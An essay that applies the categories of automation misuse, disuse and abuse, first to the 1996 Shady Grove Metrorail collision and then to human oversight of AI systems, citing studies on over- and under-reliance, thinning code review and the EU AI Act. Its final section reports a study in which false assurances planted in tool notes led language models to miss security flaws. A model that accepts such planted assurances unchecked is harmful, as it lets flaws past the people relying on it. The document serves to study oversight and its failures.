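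Managers stopped all this in November 1995. Over four wet days, an unusual number of wheels had developed flat spots, which form when wheels slide along the rail. An engineering memo attributed the flat spots to manual driving and recommended curtailing it during winter storms. The director who received the memo wanted more tests and did not pass the recommendation on. On 17 November the control room's superintendent nevertheless told controllers to allow manual driving only in an emergency, but nobody defined what counted as one.

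Few people knew about the ban. The general manager, the head of safety and an instructor who trained operators had not heard of it before it took effect. Train operators received a separate memo requiring permission to drive by hand, which implied that they could get it.

The early results were poor. Metrorail recorded 14 station overruns in the first 17 days of November and 49 in the remaining 13, although less rain and snow fell in the second period. The ban was supposed to reduce flat wheels, but they rose from 82 in the six weeks before it to 92 in the six weeks after. The investigators acknowledged that other factors might have contributed, but they found no sign that managers had looked at the figures.

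On the night of the collision, trains began overrunning platforms soon after ten o'clock. One controller said he asked the superintendent several times to allow manual driving, and the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not remember being asked, but said he would have refused. Train T-111 overran one station by four cars and the next, Rockville, by one. Because its front car was outside Rockville station, the train could not receive the 59 mph limit in force there, so the computer defaulted to the highest speed for the track, 75 mph.

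The operator reported the speed straight away, and the controller told him to stay in automatic mode. The controller told investigators that he had been worried, but that ordering manual driving would have "put my job on the line". Metrorail's rules allowed the operator to stop the train, but he had been driving trains for about two months. He could not slow down without either stopping or switching to manual, both against the controller's instructions.

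The train could not stop in time. Metrorail's designers had spaced the signals on the assumption that trains could slow by at least 1.65 mph every second. The specification for the equipment that kept wheels from sliding allowed only 0.88 on very slippery track, and T-111 managed about 1.1. With steady braking from 75 mph, a train needs about 2,500 feet to stop at the designers' rate and about 3,750 at T-111's. T-111 had 2,822 feet to its stopping point at the platform and 3,422 to the standing train. From 59 mph, it would have needed about 2,300 feet, even on the slippery track.

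NTSB investigators found that this mismatch had probably existed for most of Metrorail's history. Manual driving in bad weather had hidden it, because operators braked by judgment. Metrorail's documents contained the relevant figures, but officials said they learned of the mismatch only after the collision. Officials had known that an overrun could make a train default to the top speed.

The investigators blamed management for three failures. It had made automatic driving standard in all weather without understanding the system's limits, and it had kept controllers from using their own judgment. It had also failed to enforce a rule against leaving standby trains on the arrival track, which many staff knew about only by word of mouth. Only the first two are abuse of automation, because the third could have caused a collision even on a railway without computers.

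Shady Grove supports the claim that abuse encourages misuse. The superintendent said that at the time he had "100 percent confidence in the system", and controllers who doubted it deferred to it anyway. Shady Grove is weaker evidence that abuse encourages disuse, since the ban left little opportunity to switch anything off. The controller's requests for manual driving were a reasonable response to trains that weren't stopping, though a manager who considered automatic driving the safest mode might have seen them as disuse.

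### Mismatched expectations

In a 2008 review of Parasuraman and Riley's article, John Lee stressed mismatched expectations among designers, managers and operators, and the vicious cycles that result. The Metrorail accident fits this reading closely. Metrorail's designers expected a certain braking rate, and its managers expected the design to be safe in snow. Before the accident, the superintendent asked whether to stop a train running at 75 mph, and someone told him to let it continue. Afterward, the deputy general manager said that running at that speed was a bad decision and that staff should have slowed the train.

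The managers banned manual driving partly because they suspected that operators braked badly. The ban could easily have started a vicious cycle. Without regular practice, operators would probably have become worse at driving, which would have seemed to justify the ban. Alarms can produce a similar cycle if a designer responds to missed warnings by making the system more sensitive, and operators respond to the extra false alarms by ignoring more alarms.

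Some influential later work, such as Dzindolet and colleagues' framework and Lee and See's review of trust, kept misuse and disuse but gave little attention to abuse. Misuse and disuse suit experiments, because a researcher can give students an automated aid and count their mistakes. Abuse is much harder to study this way, because the researcher would have to randomly assign organizations such as railways to good or bad management.

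Without the category of abuse, though, the remaining categories describe only what the operator did. The controller at Shady Grove already doubted the automation but lacked permission to act on his doubts. Someone using only misuse and disuse might recommend that he calibrate his trust better, because he relied on the automation too much, but training in trust would not have given him that permission.

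### Should the operator have the final say?

Parasuraman and Riley advised designers to keep operators involved and in charge, even where full automation could perform a function better. They argued that only a human can bear responsibility for the system's safety.

This advice has a drawback when the machine is better than the person. Wickens and Colcombe summarise earlier research in which people with a highly reliable aid did better than people alone, but worse than they would have done by always following the aid. Metrorail's managers also had some reason to prefer the computer, because most of the system's accidents and incidents had involved human error. In 1982, a train in manual mode took the wrong track and derailed. A supervisor who did not realise this kept trying to pull it back, and it struck a concrete wall, killing three passengers.

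The argument from responsibility doesn't settle whether the operator should have authority, because designers and managers are human too. The concept of abuse implies that they should answer for the automation they build and impose. A railway could hold them responsible for an automatic brake that no driver can override. A stronger reason to give the operator authority is that the operator can see conditions the designer could not foresee, such as ice on a particular stretch of track.

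Authority can also be divided. In Metrorail's manual mode, the computer still applied the brakes if a train exceeded the track's maximum speed and the operator did not react within two seconds. After the collision, Metrorail set a limit of 49 mph in bad weather and told controllers to stop any train with a higher speed setting and have its operator drive it manually from there. Controllers no longer had to decide whether a high speed was an emergency. Such a rule works only for dangers someone has foreseen, so operators also need the right to stop a train for other reasons and enough practice to drive it afterwards.

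Hollnagel and Dekker, who reject the view of people as system components, would object to how this discussion divides work between people and machines. They say that human factors researchers have compared people with machines by the standards of machines since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed deciding which functions each should perform, and that engineers then try to make people less variable through training, procedures and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this variability keeps systems running, because the work people do always differs from the work designers imagine. In one study they cite, operating theatre staff had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each operation to make it usable, and did so routinely enough that they called the result the "normal" screen.

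Twenty years of manual driving in bad weather is as good an example as any in their paper. Operators had been compensating for a design fault that nobody knew about. But manual driving had also contributed to the 1982 accident, so variability is not always an asset. Hollnagel and Dekker agree that it has to stay within acceptable limits. Managers have to set those limits, often with one-sided evidence. Metrorail's managers had weekly counts of flat wheels, but no count of the overruns that operators had avoided by braking early.

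## Do the categories hold for human oversight of AI?

Organisations that use people to check AI outputs often have the same kind of one-sided evidence as Metrorail's managers had. They can easily count the outputs a checker approved, but they seldom know how many of those were wrong.

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system's outputs or actions and correcting or stopping them when necessary. For an overseer, misuse is approving wrong outputs and disuse is rejecting or ignoring right ones. Abuse is giving someone an oversight role that nobody could perform, perhaps because the outputs arrive too fast to read or because the overseer has no authority to stop them. Use changes most, because many overseers can't choose whether the system runs. They decide only whether to accept its outputs.

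### Measuring misuse and disuse

Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an overseer approves or rejects each output.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| Rejected | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The overseer approves 60% of the wrong outputs and rejects only about 2% of the right ones. The overall approval rate of 94% seems reasonable for a system that is right 90% of the time, but much better and much worse overseers could have the same rate. One might approve all 900 right outputs and 40 of the 100 wrong ones, and another might approve 840 right outputs and all 100 wrong ones.

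The benefit also depends on how often the overseer replaces a rejected output with a correct one. If all 60 replacements are correct, 60 errors remain instead of 100. If half are wrong, 90 remain, and the organisation has paid for 1,000 checks to prevent ten errors.

These rates don't show whether the overseer could have done better, since someone who approves a wrong output may have had no way of knowing it was wrong. Experimenters can partly solve this by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They then count how often people who were right switched to a wrong AI answer, and how often people who were wrong didn't adopt a correct one.

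### What doctors and quiz players did

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this method with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer to each, along with the medical texts it cited. The physicians judged whether each text supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

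When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of 171 cases. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of 48 cases. Both failure rates were about 35%, but under-reliance led to more wrong answers because the AI was usually right.

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited text supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the experimenters didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

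Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) also found that under-reliance was the more common error in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They ran a quiz tournament with 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1. On some questions, each human team gave an answer, saw the answers and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

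Agreement made both under-reliance and over-reliance more common. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A second AI can therefore reinforce a person's mistake as well as expose it.

On other questions, the AI could answer without asking the team, and the team's only control was to mute it for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues compared the teams' muting decisions with the best choice in hindsight. Teams muted the AI too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, but the early decisions were further off, by almost ten questions in a game of 20. The same players could therefore rely on an AI slightly too long most of the time and occasionally give up on it far too soon.

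*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model* describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. They seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the dermatologists.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 observations, and the model was wrong in 120 of them. Adopting the wrong prediction did harm in 12, or 0.2% of the total. The harm rate among the 120 errors, 10%, is more informative because pathologists can only adopt a wrong prediction when the model makes one. Even 10% may understate the problem, because pathologists would have misjudged some of the 120 on their own.

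### Twice as much code

Outside experiments, the correct answers are usually not known. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer. The developers reached it ten months later, when the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

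The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would probably have reverted more changes if many had quickly broken something. But the revert rate doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody knows which of the approved changes were wrong. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the rate excludes security flaws that nobody has found. He and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

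Reviewers seem to have had less time for all code, and the figures also don't show that they were more lenient with AI's. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organisations with AI projects. Comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, whether or not the code change showed signs of AI use. However, human reviewers covered AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

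In an experiment, a reviewer who approved faulty code without reading it would count as misusing automation. At this company, part of the cause may have been that there was a target for output but none for review, which is closer to abuse. Letting software do some reviews can still be sensible if managers know which changes nobody has read. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for review too, and deciding in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer.

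### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* web page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that people may trust the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article contains no similar warning about rejecting correct outputs.

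Awareness is a weak safeguard, since teaching Skitka's participants about automation errors prevented only some of their mistakes. Awareness is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a manual mentions automation bias, but would learn more by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches.

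For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them passed 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, only 36% would get past both. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since both would be looking at the same images and suggested match. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

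These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also weakened a separate duty, so organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

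### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He thought the evidence suggested that people can't reliably correct the algorithms they supervise. If the law treats human oversight as a safeguard anyway, an agency can adopt a flawed system and cite the person overseeing it as protection. That person may then take the blame for harm that the agency or the vendor caused. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, such a rule would encourage abuse. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

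Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, share much of this concern. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the power to do so. But they don't think oversight should depend on one person at a screen, and this provides the basis for a good reply to Green. In their example, an AI system looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual readings, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the system's performance. Other staff can retrain or redesign the system.

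The overseer in the table shows why this could work. If specialists carefully rechecked a random 200 of the 940 approved outputs, they would find about 13 errors on average. The organisation would then know it had a problem, even though the overseer had missed all of those errors. The dermatologists also kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. Oversight can therefore work, but organisations may still pay only for the person at the screen. Green's demand for evidence would address that risk more directly than a duty to enable awareness.

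Other proposals would give people less to check. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, suggests deciding separately for each piece of work whether to rely on automatic checks, human judgement or no AI at all. In a demonstration on part of an aircraft wing, an AI-written program for the part's shape had to pass 23 automatic checks. Tan left the stress results to an engineer's judgement where the evidence was insufficient. Fatigue doesn't affect automatic checks, but they can only test what someone has thought to specify.

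Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine sailor who monitors security alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. They expect an overloaded sailor either to ignore the display or to approve whatever it suggests, so the same workload could produce either disuse or misuse. Their proposed software would hold back minor alerts when the crew is busy, log them for later audit, and occasionally require the sailor to review a case anyway. They have not yet tested whether the software helps.

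The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab shows how hard it can be to apply the categories after a disaster. It killed about 120 children at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* covers reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the US military choose targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

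If analysts had current information showing that the target was a school and approved it because the software recommended it, that was misuse. If they had only outdated information, they might have made the same mistake without AI. If commanders left them no time to check, that was abuse. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But we can't tell from that figure which explanation is right, because it doesn't show how many people reviewed each target or how long they had.

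### What has changed since 1997

The automation in the early experiments usually did one job, and its errors were clear. A language model can do many jobs, some much better than others. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this versatility can make a model seem competent at everything. The quiz players learned to mute their AI teammates more often on topics the AI was weak on, but they found out within moments whether an answer was right. A lawyer who asks a model for advice on an unfamiliar point may not find out whether it was right for years. Many outputs are also only partly right, or a matter of opinion. A report with a sound conclusion and one invented reference doesn't fit either column of the table.

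When an AI explains its answer, people may have to check it against evidence the AI chose. Skitka's participants could instead catch the aid's errors by looking at gauges that were always right. The experiment with dermatologists required them to judge every text the AI cited, but some of those texts made a wrong answer look well supported. Because the dermatologists did look at the evidence, inattention explains less of their over-reliance than it did in the simulator. Explanations can also help. In the quiz, those that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

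Some overseers now know less than the system they oversee. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. That result looks like disuse. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. Less able people can still contribute if their mistakes differ from the AI's. The quiz teams knew less than their AI teammates, but the people and AI together did better than either alone.

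The definition of misuse becomes harder to apply when the overseer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the system is better on average, then under Dzindolet and colleagues' test, the overseer should rely on it, even though some of its errors will get through. Calling each approved error misuse would blame the overseer for following the best available policy. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) suggest that AI systems give more warnings when users work outside their expertise. Their pilot showed that models could adjust their warnings in this way, but didn't test whether people made better decisions.

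AI systems can also rely too much on other automation. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that appeared to come from a program-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. Across 11 model configurations, false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

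Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help, much as telling Skitka's participants to verify hadn't helped them. Adding a separate step to check each note against the code raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The models' behaviour resembles misuse, though fatigue and a wish to save effort are unlikely to explain it. This behaviour matters for human oversight because many people now review code only after an automated reviewer has examined it. If they approve the code because the automated reviewer did, they may be relying on an assurance that neither has checked.
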